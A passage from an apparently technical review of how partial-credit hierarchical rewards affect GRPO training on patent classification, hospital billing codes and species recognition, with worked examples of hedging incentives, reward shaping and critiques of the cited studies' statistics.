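One benefit of the division is that it gives extra weight to inputs on which the model nearly always fails. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Developers who drop the division so that near misses count for less may therefore slow learning on the hardest inputs. *Max Out GRPO Signal* nevertheless leaves the division out because it inflates the advantage of a rare success.

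The weight matters again when a group has a third score. If one rollout gives the correct answer, H03L, one answers H04L and six answer G01R, the advantages are about +2.61, +0.04 and −0.44. The update then strongly reinforces the correct answer and barely reinforces H04L. So the choice of weight has the least influence in groups with near misses but no correct answer, which are the groups that partial credit was meant to help.

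### When the most likely leaf is not the best answer

So far the correct code has been certain, and the correct answer has always had the highest score. But a model often can't tell from the text which code the patent office chose. For example, the office classified the patent for a DNA sequence and the plants that contain it under A01H, while the trained model chose C12N. Suppose that among patents the model can't distinguish from this one, 40% belong to A01H, 35% to C12N and 25% to C12Q, which covers tests involving enzymes, nucleic acids or microorganisms.

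An answer's average final-only reward is the probability that it is correct. Under partial credit, C12N also receives 0.524 when the correct code is C12Q, because the two codes share a section and a class.

| Answer | Average final-only reward | Average partial-credit reward |
|---|---|---|
| A01H | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C12N | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.524 = 0.481 |
| C12Q | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.524 = 0.433 |

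A01H is the best answer under the final-only reward, but C12N is the best under partial credit. Even C12Q, the least likely of the three, has a higher expected reward than A01H under partial credit. A model that learns to answer C12N is hedging, giving up five percentage points of subclass accuracy on these patents to get the section and class right 60% of the time instead of 40%.

If training maximized the average reward, a smaller credit would prevent this. C12N has a higher average reward than A01H only if 0.35 + 0.25w is greater than 0.40, so the credit w for a correct class must be greater than 0.2. This threshold doesn't hold under GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In groups where every rollout answers either A01H or C12N, the A01H rollouts have the positive advantage when the correct code is A01H. The C12N rollouts have it when the correct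 code is C12N or C12Q, and the size of their advantage doesn't depend on w. C12N is therefore the better answer in 60% of these groups, and training shifts the model towards it even if w is only 0.05.

Groups that also contain C12Q behave differently, but this simple example shows that reducing the weights does not reliably stop hedging under standard GRPO. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for combined rewards, where training can settle on whichever reward is easier to earn.

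### The one-half result

If one leaf has a probability of at least one half, it is the best answer under both rewards, so hedging can help only when the model is less certain than that. This holds for any weights, provided that the leaf has some weight and the program derives the higher levels from the leaf.

To prove it, let a be the likely leaf, P its probability, and b any other leaf. Let m be the credit for answering a when b is correct. Credit depends only on which levels the two leaves share, so m is also the credit for answering b when a is correct. We then compare the rewards for answering a and b in every possible case.

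1. If a is correct, answering a earns 1 and answering b earns m, so a is ahead by 1 − m.
2. If b is correct, a is behind by 1 − m.
3. If the correct leaf is some third leaf that branches off above the point where a and b separate, it has the same levels in common with both. The two answers earn the same.
4. If the third leaf branches off at or below that point, both answers earn at least m and less than 1. So a is behind by less than 1 − m, if it is behind at all.

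The first case has probability P. The other cases together have probability 1 − P, and in none of them is a behind by more than 1 − m. The average reward for a therefore exceeds the average for b by at least

(1 − m)P − (1 − m)(1 − P) = (1 − m)(2P − 1)

which is zero or more when P is at least one half. If P is exactly one half, the two answers can tie only if b has the other half, and then they also tie under the final-only reward.

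No lower threshold would work in every case. If A01H had a probability of 0.49, C12N 0.48 and C12Q 0.03, C12N would earn 0.48 + 0.03 × 0.524, or about 0.496, slightly more than the 0.49 A01H would earn.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) proved the corresponding result for image classifiers in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*. They measured the severity of a mistake by the height of the lowest category that contains both the predicted and the correct class, and showed that the threshold of one half holds for a tree of any shape. They also observed that modern image classifiers are often overconfident and give their top class a probability above one half on many test images.

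The two rewards should therefore disagree most often on ambiguous inputs. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To Each Metric Its Decoding* by blurring images. They calculated the best answer under several hierarchical scores and compared it with the answers from common rules, such as choosing the most likely leaf. On clear images the answers usually matched, and using the best answer improved most scores by 1% to 5%. The gap widened as the images became blurrier. Patent classification may be closer to the blurred images, since even the best model in the study misclassified 40% of the US patents. However, error rates alone don't show how often a model was unsure.

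### Scoring the levels separately

If the program checks each of the patent model's three boxes on its own, the answer with the highest average reward can contradict itself. With the same hypothetical percentages, the most likely section is C and the most likely class is C12, both at 60%, but the most likely subclass is A01H at 40%. A model that puts C, C12 and A01H in its three boxes earns

0.159 × 0.60 + 0.365 × 0.60 + 0.476 × 0.40 ≈ 0.505

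on average. This is more than C12N with its own section and class, which earns 0.481, although no patent can be in class C12 and subclass A01H at the same time.

Checking each level separately removes the reason to hedge at the leaf. The model can get credit for C and C12 in the first two boxes and still put its best guess, A01H, in the third. This contradiction doesn't reduce subclass accuracy, so it is harmless if the user needs only the last box, but it is a serious fault if people also use the section and class or read the justifications.

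A program can prevent contradictions by working out every level from the last code, or by giving no reward when the codes disagree. Either rule brings back the incentive to hedge. In the patent study, contradictory answers were probably rare however the program checked the boxes, because the models had learned from thousands of consistent examples and GRPO can strengthen only the answers a model samples.

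### When hedging is the right behaviour

Hedging lowers leaf accuracy, but leaf accuracy is not always the right measure. If an office used the predicted class to send an application to a department and an examiner there chose the subclass, C12N would be the more useful answer for the DNA patent, because the application would reach the right department more often. C12N would be the worse answer for a search engine that retrieved patents by exact subclass. Karthik and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a car for a bus is better than mistaking it for a lamppost.

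The reward should then reflect how useful near misses are in practice. The patent weights depend on the number of categories at each level, not on how much harm a wrong subclass does. Giving 0.524 credit for a correct class assumes that it is worth slightly more than half as much as a fully correct answer, and for most applications nobody has checked that assumption.

The average severity of a model's errors can also fall just because the model makes more mild ones. Karthik and colleagues found this when they trained image classifiers with other researchers' hierarchy-aware methods. The classifiers' errors were milder on average, but mostly because they made additional mild errors on top of the severe ones, and their accuracy fell. For example, a model with ten errors of severity 6 has an average severity of 6. If it makes ten more errors of severity 1, the average improves to 3.5, although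 the model has become worse.

Another option is to train for the correct leaf and account for the severity of mistakes afterwards. Karthik and colleagues use the probabilities from an ordinary classifier to choose the answer with the lowest expected severity of error. This takes a few lines of code and no retraining, and different users can rate the severity of mistakes differently while using the same model. However, the method needs reliable probabilities. An image classifier gives a probability for each class directly, but a language model that writes out its reasoning would have to produce many answers so that a program could count how often each code appeared.

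A system could also give a less specific answer. Plaud and colleagues restate a result that if the penalty for a mistake is the number of steps in the tree between the answer and the correct category, the best answer is the most specific category with a probability above one half. *Bayes-optimal Hierarchical Classification over Asymmetric Tree-Distance Loss* (2018) proves the key part, that a category with a probability below one half can't be the best answer. For the DNA patent, the best answer is C12, which has a probability of 60%. The patent models always have to name a subclass, so when they hedge, they answer C12N, which looks confident but is probably wrong.

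### Potential-based reward shaping

Reinforcement learning has a well-known method for adding intermediate rewards without changing the best behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied a learner that moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step. Developers often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but learners sometimes exploit them. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that a learner may keep circling through the same states if each circuit earns a positive total reward.

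The solution is to give every state a number, called its potential, that measures how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential and γ is a discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 1, the learner gains exactly as much by moving to a better state as it loses by moving back, so a cycle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best. They also proved that no other form has this guarantee for every environment, unless one knows more about the environment in advance.

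For a patent label, the states are the partly written answers, and the potential can be the credit earned so far. With γ = 1 and H03L as the correct code, the rewards for each step would be as follows.

| Answer | Section | Class | Subclass, then stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H03L | +0.159 | +0.365 | −0.524 + 1 | 1 |
| H03K | +0.159 | +0.365 | −0.524 | 0 |
| G01R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All finished answers must have the same potential, here zero, so the last step removes the credit for the section and class and leaves only the final-only reward of 1 for the correct leaf. Under the partial-credit reward, this credit remains, so H03K still receives 0.524 more than G01R. This difference makes C12N the best answer in the uncertain case, and no potential can produce this difference.

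If the condition fails, partial credit can change the best answer. The best answer still stays the same when the correct code is clear from the text or when one leaf has a probability of at least one half.

Potential-based shaping would have no effect in the patent study's training setup. GRPO uses one total reward per rollout, and with shaping, the totals in the table are the same as under the final-only reward. Shaping can help only if the algorithm gives different credit to different tokens. Training could then reinforce the tokens for H03 and discourage the K that follows, which summed partial credit can't do.

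Singh and colleagues tested a reward of this general kind on maths problems. They estimated the chance of success at several points in a solution and credited each segment with the change in that chance. With the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.5 points higher than with a final-only reward. But the extra continuations needed for the estimates made up 91% of all generated tokens, and with the same number of tokens the model scored 14.3 points lower than with the final-only reward. Hierarchical labels would not need these continuations, since a program can compute the potential directly from the correct code. Jiang and colleagues compared only rewards for whole answers, so their tie doesn't show whether credit that distinguishes the levels within an answer would help.

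## Hospital billing codes: the strictest reward did best

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals for each inpatient stay according to its diagnosis-related group (DRG) code. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs*, the billing-code study that tried GRPO without SFT, also compared three rewards. A strict reward, given only for a fully correct code, led to 40.1% accuracy, while two partial-credit rewards led to 38.5% and 38.1%. On patents, the choice between strict and partial-credit rewards changed subclass accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

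### One code with two parts

A DRG code combines two findings about a hospital stay. The first is the principal diagnosis (the main reason for the admission), or the principal procedure if the patient had surgery. The second is a severity status, which depends on whether the patient's secondary conditions include a complication or comorbidity (CC), a major one (MCC), or neither. Together they determine one of over 700 codes.

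In one example from the study, a patient had chest pain and an ECG that suggested a heart attack, but an examination found normal coronary arteries. The model answered "other circulatory system diagnoses with CC".

Patent codes form a tree in which each level contains the next, so a model can't choose the right class in the wrong section. But the two parts of a DRG code, illness and severity, can be right or wrong separately. A model that names the wrong illness can easily get the severity right by luck, because there are only three severity statuses. Some diagnoses use fewer. The codes for gastroenteritis, for example, distinguish only between stays with and without an MCC.

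Developers could still treat a DRG code as a two-level tree, with the diagnosis above the severity. A model would then get no credit for a correct severity with the wrong diagnosis, although both partial-credit rewards in the study gave credit for this.

### Three ways to score a wrong code

DRG-Sapphire is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a public research database. It reads the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay, then writes its reasoning and the official description of the billing code.

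For the reward comparison, Qwen was first trained with SFT on 2,362 cases, 1% of the full training set. It had written the reasoning for these cases after seeing the correct codes. An expert found the logic sound but the facts often wrong, including whether a condition counted as a CC or an MCC. Qwen was then trained with GRPO for one pass through 46,758 cases, a subset of the data, with eight rollouts per case. The rewards were as follows:

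| Answer | Strict | Dense | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnosis or procedure only | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Severity only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Valid code, neither part right | 0 | −0.5 (implied) | not stated |
| Invalid code | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The formula for the dense reward doesn't cover a valid code with both parts wrong. The −0.5 comes from an appendix, which defines a hard case as one where all eight rollouts score −0.5 under the dense reward and 0 under the strict one. Answers in the wrong layout lose 2 points under every reward, and the program doesn't check their codes.

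Even the strict reward distinguishes between some wrong answers, because it penalises invalid codes. If all eight rollouts are wrong but only some of their codes exist, the rewards still differ within the group, and training favours the real codes.

The dense reward gives substantial credit to near misses. Under standard GRPO, only the relative distances between scores matter, so the scores can be rescaled to make no match 0 and a full match 1. On that scale, the right diagnosis alone gets 0.8 and the right severity alone gets 0.4. A patent code with the right class but the wrong subclass got 0.524.

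### More near misses, fewer exact matches

Each trained model answered 26,244 test cases eight times. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of the eight answers. Pass@8 is the share of cases where at least one of the eight was correct, and the majority score is the accuracy of the most frequent answer.

| Score (%) | Strict | Dense | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code, Pass@1 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 38.1 |
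| Full code, majority of eight | 40.9 | 39.3 | 40.0 |
| Full code, Pass@8 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 51.3 |
| Diagnosis or procedure, Pass@1 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Severity, Pass@1 | 47.6 | 47.8 | 48.2 |

The strict reward had the best Pass@1 and majority score, but the balanced reward had the best Pass@8. A hospital bills with one code, so the researchers think the first answer is the one that matters. A tool that showed a human coder several suggestions might do better with the balanced reward.

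Accuracy on the separate parts barely changed. The dense reward gave 1.5 points for a correct diagnosis, but the model trained with it got the diagnosis right slightly less often than the model trained with the strict reward. The balanced reward gave the most credit for severity, but severity accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Under the strict reward, 52.8% of answers had the right diagnosis and 40.1% were full matches, with both the diagnosis and the severity right, so 12.7% had the right diagnosis but the wrong severity. The same subtraction for the other scores gives the breakdown below.

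| Share of answers (%) | Strict | Dense | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 40.1 | 38.5 | 38.1 |
| Diagnosis or procedure only | 12.7 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Severity only | 7.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Neither | 39.7 | 38.2 | 37.8 |

With partial credit, near misses rose from 20.2% of answers to 23.3% and 24.1%. They replaced some completely wrong answers, but also some completely right ones. One would expect this increase, because partial credit rewards near misses.

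The trade gave the dense-trained model little advantage even on the dense reward. If every answer in the last row was a valid code, the dense-trained model would earn an average dense reward of 0.84 on the test cases, compared with 0.83 for the strict-trained model.

### Sampling error and training runs

The choice of test cases can't easily explain the 1.6-point gap between the strict and dense rewards. With 26,244 cases and an accuracy of 40.1%, the standard error is at most 0.30 points. Even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.43 points, and the gap is almost four times that. The patent test set was about a tenth of the size, too small to show whether a gap like this was real.

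The researchers report only one training run per reward. The error bars in their charts show the spread between eight sets of answers from a single trained model, not how much the result would change if training were repeated with a different random seed. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and a gap of 1.6 points would be unusual. If runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation of the difference would be 1.4 points, and the same gap would be unremarkable.

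The strict reward was also one of 17 changes that the researchers compared with the same baseline run, which used the dense reward. Seven of the 17 raised Pass@1. DAPO's loss, which weights every token equally regardless of answer length, also reached 40.1%, and leaving out the hard cases gave 40.4%. If the baseline scored slightly low by chance, all of these changes would look better than they were. That wouldn't explain the strict reward's 2.0-point lead over the balanced reward, because neither of those runs was the baseline.

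The same study's larger experiments, which used the full training set and much more SFT, offer a partial check. Their best configuration combined the strict reward with DAPO's loss and a drift penalty that faded during training, and it beat ordinary GRPO by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Three of these comparisons also included a version without the fading penalty, which differed from ordinary GRPO only in the strict reward and DAPO's loss.

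| Share of data used for SFT | Ordinary GRPO | Strict reward and DAPO's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| 90% | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| 95% | 53.5% | 53.0% |

The average difference is close to zero. Ordinary GRPO presumably used the dense reward, as in the smaller experiments, though the researchers don't specify the reward again here. The last row is the least reliable because so little data remained for GRPO that the researchers consider the training insufficient.

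The strict reward had an advantage after a brief SFT stage, but it mostly disappeared after a thorough one. That near-tie matches the patent result. The result after brief SFT is more surprising, because a weaker model has more groups without a correct answer, and partial credit should help most in those groups.

### Did the model settle for easier goals?

The researchers suggest that denser rewards made the model converge too early on easier goals, at the expense of the full code. The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this could happen. For example, a group might contain one full match, four answers with only the diagnosis right, and three with neither part right.

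| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage, strict | Advantage, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 1 | +2.65 | +1.15 |
| Diagnosis only | 4 | −0.38 | +0.67 |
| Neither | 3 | −0.38 | −1.28 |

Under the dense reward, the four near misses together receive about 70% of the positive weight. Training makes the wrong severity more likely even though the group contains the correct code. As the model repeats these near misses, it may produce fewer full matches for later updates to reinforce.

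The final scores only partly support this explanation. A model that had settled too early should give less varied answers and therefore have a lower Pass@8. The dense reward did produce the lowest Pass@8, but the balanced reward produced the highest.

Another possibility is that partial credit changed which answer was best. The researchers mention that sepsis is hard to code when the notes focus on a different condition, such as a urinary tract infection. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the correct code for such a patient is septicemia with MCC, and a 40% chance that it is urinary tract infection without MCC.

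| Answer | Chance of being correct | Average strict reward | Average dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia with MCC | 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Septicemia without MCC | 0% | 0 | 1.1 |
| Urinary tract infection without MCC | 40% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The best answer under the dense reward is a code that is never correct but always earns partial credit, because it combines the diagnosis from one candidate with the severity from the other. In a tree, a leaf with a probability of at least one half is always the best answer, but here septicemia with MCC would need a probability above two thirds to be best. The example depends on a complete miss scoring the implied −0.5. If a miss scored 0, septicemia with MCC would average 1.2 and be the best answer.

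Standard GRPO may weaken this incentive. In a group with only the two septicemia answers, the one with MCC scores higher 60% of the time, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. But the division doesn't seem to explain the dense reward's lower accuracy, because Pass@1 stayed at 38.5% when the researchers removed the division and kept the dense reward.

Several further experiments could separate these explanations:

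- Repeated runs with each reward would show whether there is a gap to explain.
- Scores for each part throughout training would show whether the dense reward taught the diagnosis sooner and then stalled. The final scores can't show this.
- The researchers could continue training the dense model with the strict reward. A quick recovery would suggest that the model had been hedging and still knew the better answers, while a lasting deficit would suggest that it had stopped producing them.
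- If hedging was the cause, the losses should be concentrated in cases where the notes leave both the diagnosis and the severity in doubt.

### Forcing mixed groups and skipping SFT

One argument for partial credit is that it produces more groups with mixed rewards. The researchers also tried to produce such groups directly. When all eight rollouts for a case had the same reward, the program sampled again, up to 12 times, until the rewards differed. A second version also required at least one positive reward.

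Both versions kept the rewards varied, but neither reliably helped. The second version raised Pass@1 to 39.2%, from 38.5% for the baseline, but lowered Pass@8 from 48.2% to 44.8%. Without the extra requirement, Pass@1 fell to 20.3%. The majority answer was still right 38.1% of the time, so the model had probably not forgotten the codes. It may have often failed to follow the answer format, which caused a similar pattern of scores in another checkpoint in the study.

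Resampling also made training much slower. The researchers suspect that it filled the batches with answers the model would rarely give, and then penalised the poor ones too heavily. The second version may also have had a simpler problem. If it used the dense reward, like the baseline, an answer with only the severity right scored 0.5 and met the requirement, so many of the groups it accepted may have contained no correct code.

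The study's failed attempts at GRPO without SFT might have tested whether partial credit helps a model that never finds a correct code. But neither *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* nor its conference slides specify which reward those runs used. If they used the strict reward, failure would be expected, since no rollout succeeds. If they used the dense reward, which was the study's baseline elsewhere, then partial credit failed where it could have helped most.

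Partial credit could fail there because the model must write the official description of a code, and an invalid code scores −1.5 under all three rewards. A model that recognises heart failure but doesn't know Medicare's wording may score −1.5 in every rollout, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from. The SFT data included the complete list of codes, so SFT taught the model that wording.

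### Graded rewards for diagnosis codes

Hospitals also record individual diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Like patent codes, ICD codes form a tree, which runs from chapters to categories to full codes. Unlike DRG codes, they usually come in sets, because one stay can involve many conditions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, rewarded each answer with the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, for the set of codes for one hospital stay. This reward gives partial credit for an incomplete set but none for a wrong code that is close to the right one in the tree. With the full range of codes, GRPO raised the micro F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 45.8% after SFT to 56.5% on one dataset, and from 52.0% to 58.6% on another. With only the 50 most common codes, the gains were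 1.0 and 0.6 points.

None of the main experiments rewarded only a perfect set of codes, so they can't show how much of the gain came from partial credit. A model would seldom receive such a reward. If a patient had ten codes and the model had an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it would get the whole set right only 11% of the time.

*DeepICD-R1* (Röhr, Steffek and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the patent experiment, with a reward that follows the chapter, category and full code. The abstract attributes the results to hierarchical supervision and verifiable rewards together, and gives no separate score for exact match. By default, DATEXIS's accompanying code gives 15 points for an exact match and deducts 0.2 for an unmatched prediction. If these scores are added together, an extra guess raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being right is above about 1.3%,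 which could encourage a model to list too many codes.

The same group released a version trained without SFT, DATEXIS's *DeepICD-R1-zero-32B*, but its description gives no scores to compare with the failed DRG runs. *Accurate and explainable ICD-10 coding*, a manuscript submitted to PeerJ Computer Science, reports that reinforcement learning with a reward adapted to the hierarchy raised micro F1 from 64.0% to 66.7%. That method also changed how training calculates the advantages, and the manuscript reports no results for an exact-match version. *Dr. Assistant* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used graded similarity between ICD codes only to test its diagnostic model. The training reward came from another language model, which compared the answers with reference answers.

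## Species recognition: rewarding order, family and genus

Partial credit brought no clear gain on patents, and the models trained with it on billing codes were slightly less accurate, but one result on bird photographs favours it. Biologists sort species into genera, genera into families and families into orders. In *TaxonRL*, von Klinski and Schall (2026) trained a model to look at pairs of bird photographs, name the order, family and genus of both birds, and then say whether they belong to the same species. With credit for the names, 91.7% of its final answers were correct, compared with 89.8% for a version rewarded only for the final answer.

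### Three terms in one reward

The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text. Shown a bee-eater and a kingfisher, it names their shared order, Coraciiformes, and then their different families, Meropidae and Alcedinidae. It ends with a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the species are the same, and the evaluation splits these numbers into "same" and "different" at 0.5. GRPO compares 16 such rollouts for each pair. Their reward is

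R = 0.4 × format + 0.3 × answer + 0.3 × names

The format term is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The names term is the share of the three levels that are correct, so each level adds 0.1. The answer term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the truth. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would reward wrong answers, but the text calls the term a negative cross-entropy, so this is probably a slip.)

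The format term has the largest weight but almost no influence. The untrained model already followed the format 99.3% of the time, so the term is almost always the same for every rollout in a group.

The other two terms have equal weights but different effects. A correct answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.3 × ln 0.9, or −0.03, and a wrong answer with the same confidence adds 0.3 × ln 0.1, or −0.69. The gap of 0.66 is more than twice the most that all three names can add. A wrong answer with all three names correct can outscore a correct answer with no correct names only when the model is less than about 73% confident.

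### Why a correct answer still leaves something to reward

The answer "different species" doesn't include an order, family or genus, so a model can get it right by guessing or after misidentifying both birds. A correct patent subclass does include the section and class, so partial credit for patents can only distinguish between wrong answers.

Credit for the names can therefore produce a training signal even when every final answer in a group is correct. Suppose all 16 rollouts say, with equal confidence, that the bee-eater and the kingfisher are different species, but four of them get the families wrong. A final-only reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero. With credit for names, the twelve rollouts that get the families right score 0.1 more than the other four. Their advantage is +0.58, and the other four have an advantage of −1.73.

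Such groups were probably common late in training. Training made 60 passes over roughly 2,200 pairs, and the final-only version ended with perfect scores on test pairs from different genera, excluding pairs chosen for their visual similarity. If that version's reward depended only on whether the answer was right, many of its groups would have stopped providing a training signal, though errors in the names could still have provided one.

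On pairs of the same species, the trained model gave the right final answer 88.2% of the time but the right genus only 74.2% of the time, so in at least 14% of these pairs it reached the right answer with a wrong genus. These cases count against Von Klinski and Schall's view that the reasoning causes the answers, for which they cite the high accuracy of the taxonomic names as evidence.

Hedging is also less of a concern, because the program scores the names and the final answer separately.

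### A gain of six bird pairs

The bird photographs come from a dataset of 3,166 pairs. Von Klinski and Schall say they kept 15% for testing, which would be 475 pairs, and a gain of 1.9 points would be about nine of them. But no whole number of correct answers out of 475 rounds to the reported 91.7%. The scores of the two trained models fit a test set of 313 pairs, with 287 and 281 correct, so the last column below uses that size.

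| Pair | Final answer only | With credit for names | Extra pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visually similar | 72.1% | 79.4% | 5 |
| Same species | 83.7% | 83.7% | 0 |
| Same genus, different species | 89.6% | 91.7% | 1 |
| More distant relatives | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All | 89.8% | 91.7% | 6 |

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce this, using only the pairs that one version got right and the other got wrong. If there were six such pairs and all favoured the version with credit for names, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For a seven-to-one split, the figure would be 7%. For the visually similar pairs alone, even a perfect five-to-zero split would give 6%. Von Klinski and Schall call the gain "highly significant" for the hardest categories, but they report no test and only one result for each version.

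Most of the improvement over the untrained model came without rewarding correct order, family or genus names. The untrained model scored 70.9%, and SFT on reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.0 raised this only to 72.8%. GRPO that rewarded only the final answer reached 89.8%.

The five visually similar pairs are also hard to interpret. Von Klinski and Schall describe this category as similar in appearance but taxonomically distant. The pairs come from a dataset in *Neural Naturalist* (Forbes, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues, 2019). Forbes and colleagues took a starting photograph and used a network trained to recognise species to find the two closest images. That procedure does not require the species to differ, and such a network will often place two photographs of one species close together.

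A second set of results in *TaxonRL* groups all the test pairs by their true relationship. Together, the two sets imply that about 44 of the 68 visually similar pairs show the same species. The gain in this category may therefore come from recognising one species in two photographs, so it can't be credited to telling similar-looking species apart. Accuracy on different species of the same genus is also lower in the second set, at 76.8%, once the visually similar pairs are included.

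### Larger gains on fungi and individual animals

The same method produced a larger gain on a dataset of 51,400 pairs of fungi from 182 species, although the size of the gain is uncertain. The text of *TaxonRL* gives 82.9% for the final-only version and 86.9% with credit for names, while its table gives 81.8% and 88.2%. The table also has the breakdown:

| Fungi pair | Final answer only | With credit for names |
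|---|---|---|
| Same species | 77.4% | 91.2% |
| Same genus | 60.1% | 59.3% |
| Same order | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| Same class | 96.1% | 95.5% |

The test set has over 7,000 pairs, so the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain a gap of either size. But the whole gain comes from pairs of the same species, and results got slightly worse on all three kinds of pairs of different species. A model that had only become more likely to answer "same" would also produce these changes.

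However, the partial-credit model gained almost 14 points on same-species pairs and lost less than two on any other kind. A greater readiness to label pairs as the same species could explain this on its own only if the final-only model gave many same-species pairs, but few different-species pairs, a confidence just below 0.5. Von Klinski and Schall could easily check this, because the model outputs a confidence. They could move the final-only model's cut-off until it made as many mistakes on different species as the partial-credit model, and then see how much of the gain was left.

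They also tested whether a model could recognise individual animals. In this test, the model received intermediate credit for traits such as age group or sex rather than for taxonomic names. The test animals did not appear in training.

| Animals | Individuals | Final answer only | With credit for traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | 108 | 71.2% | 78.2% |
| Chimpanzee faces | 90 | 78.6% | 87.4% |
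| Sea stars | 95 | 93.9% | 95.6% |

The gains on gorillas and chimpanzees are the strongest evidence in the study that something in the method helps. They are much larger than the gain on birds and come from far more pairs. But the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs implies. If each test set contained 15% of the individuals, it would have only about 14 to 16 animals, and a few distinctive ones could affect many pairs.

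One of the printed gorilla examples also raises doubts about the reasoning of the model trained with credit for traits. The two photographs show the same silverback, an adult male, and the model correctly answers "same". But its main evidence is that both animals have a prominent silverback mane, an argument that would apply to any two silverbacks.

### Longer answers and a different prompt

The version with credit for names wrote 319 tokens per answer on average, and the final-only version wrote 121. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy by itself, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of length. Von Klinski and Schall point out that the model trained only by SFT wrote even more, 351 tokens, and scored just 72.8%. This shows that length alone is not sufficient, but not how well GRPO on the final answer would have worked with equally long reasoning.

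The prompts seem to have differed too. In von Klinski and Schall's published code, the baseline runs typically use a generic prompt, while the runs with intermediate credit use one that asks for each level in turn. The experiment that would separate these causes is missing. It would give both versions the prompt that asks for order, family and genus, check that both write the names, and reward correct names in only one.

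The closest available comparison is another version of the bird experiment, in which the model wrote only "same" or "different" for the order, the family and the genus, and earned credit when these were right. It scored 91.1%, which fits 285 correct pairs, two fewer than with the full names. These simpler labels add less information to a correct final answer. Two birds of the same species must also share a genus, a family and an order, so the labels add information only when the species differ, by showing which higher ranks the birds share. Von Klinski and Schall conclude that full names give a richer signal, but a difference of two pairs is too small to support this. The result is equally compatible with the prompt and the longer reasoning accounting for most of the improvement.

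It is also unclear whether the main runs used SFT. The paper reports that they skipped it because SFT before GRPO made no significant difference in early experiments, but the code's description lists an SFT checkpoint as the starting point for GRPO. Skipping SFT is plausible, since the untrained model was already right 70.9% of the time.

### Rewarding only the exact name

*Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) introduces VL-Taxon, which trains the same base model but rewards only the final answer. In the first of two stages, the model sees a photograph, reasons from the broadest level down and names the species. It earns the accuracy reward only if the name matches exactly, so a wrong species in the right genus earns nothing. In the second stage, the model uses its first answer to choose among four options for a given level,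 and earns the reward if it picks the correct letter. Both stages also include a format reward and use GRPO with eight rollouts.

A species name determines the genus, family and order in the taxonomy, just as a patent subclass determines the levels above it. But before VL-Taxon training, when the model identified the species correctly, it got every higher level right in only 44% to 66% of cases, depending on the dataset. After training, this rose to between 72% and 86%.

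| Test set | Species correct, before and after | All levels correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 41.3% / 60.7% | 19.4% / 43.7% |
| Plants | 41.6% / 74.4% | 17.7% / 63.0% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 65.5% / 70.9% | 43.8% / 60.7% |

The training photographs showed only plants, so the gains on animals and birds did not come from memorising species. The reward also gave no partial credit within an answer. The second stage may have helped with the higher levels, because an all-or-nothing reward can teach a level when the question asks about it separately. Without the species name from the first stage, the share of animals with every level correct fell from 43.7% to 34.6%.

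SFT mattered more here than in *TaxonRL*. Li and colleagues used half of the training species for SFT and the other half for GRPO. This combination reached 60.7% species accuracy on animals, compared with 53.8% when they used GRPO on all of the species. An unfamiliar species name is much harder to guess than "same" or "different". Li and colleagues did not train a version with credit for the genus or family, so their results show that an exact-name reward can work, but not that it works better than partial credit.

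Both methods assume that every answer goes down to the required level. A model that can answer freely may instead give a correct but vague answer, such as "dog" for a photograph of a Samoyed. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, found that ordinary fine-tuning made such answers more specific but also more often wrong. They instead judged each answer against the best one in its group of rollouts. For a golden-winged warbler, "warbler" meets the standard unless another rollout gives a more specific correct answer, such as the species. This pushes the model to be specific only where it has shown that it can be.

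## Locating photographs: country, region and city

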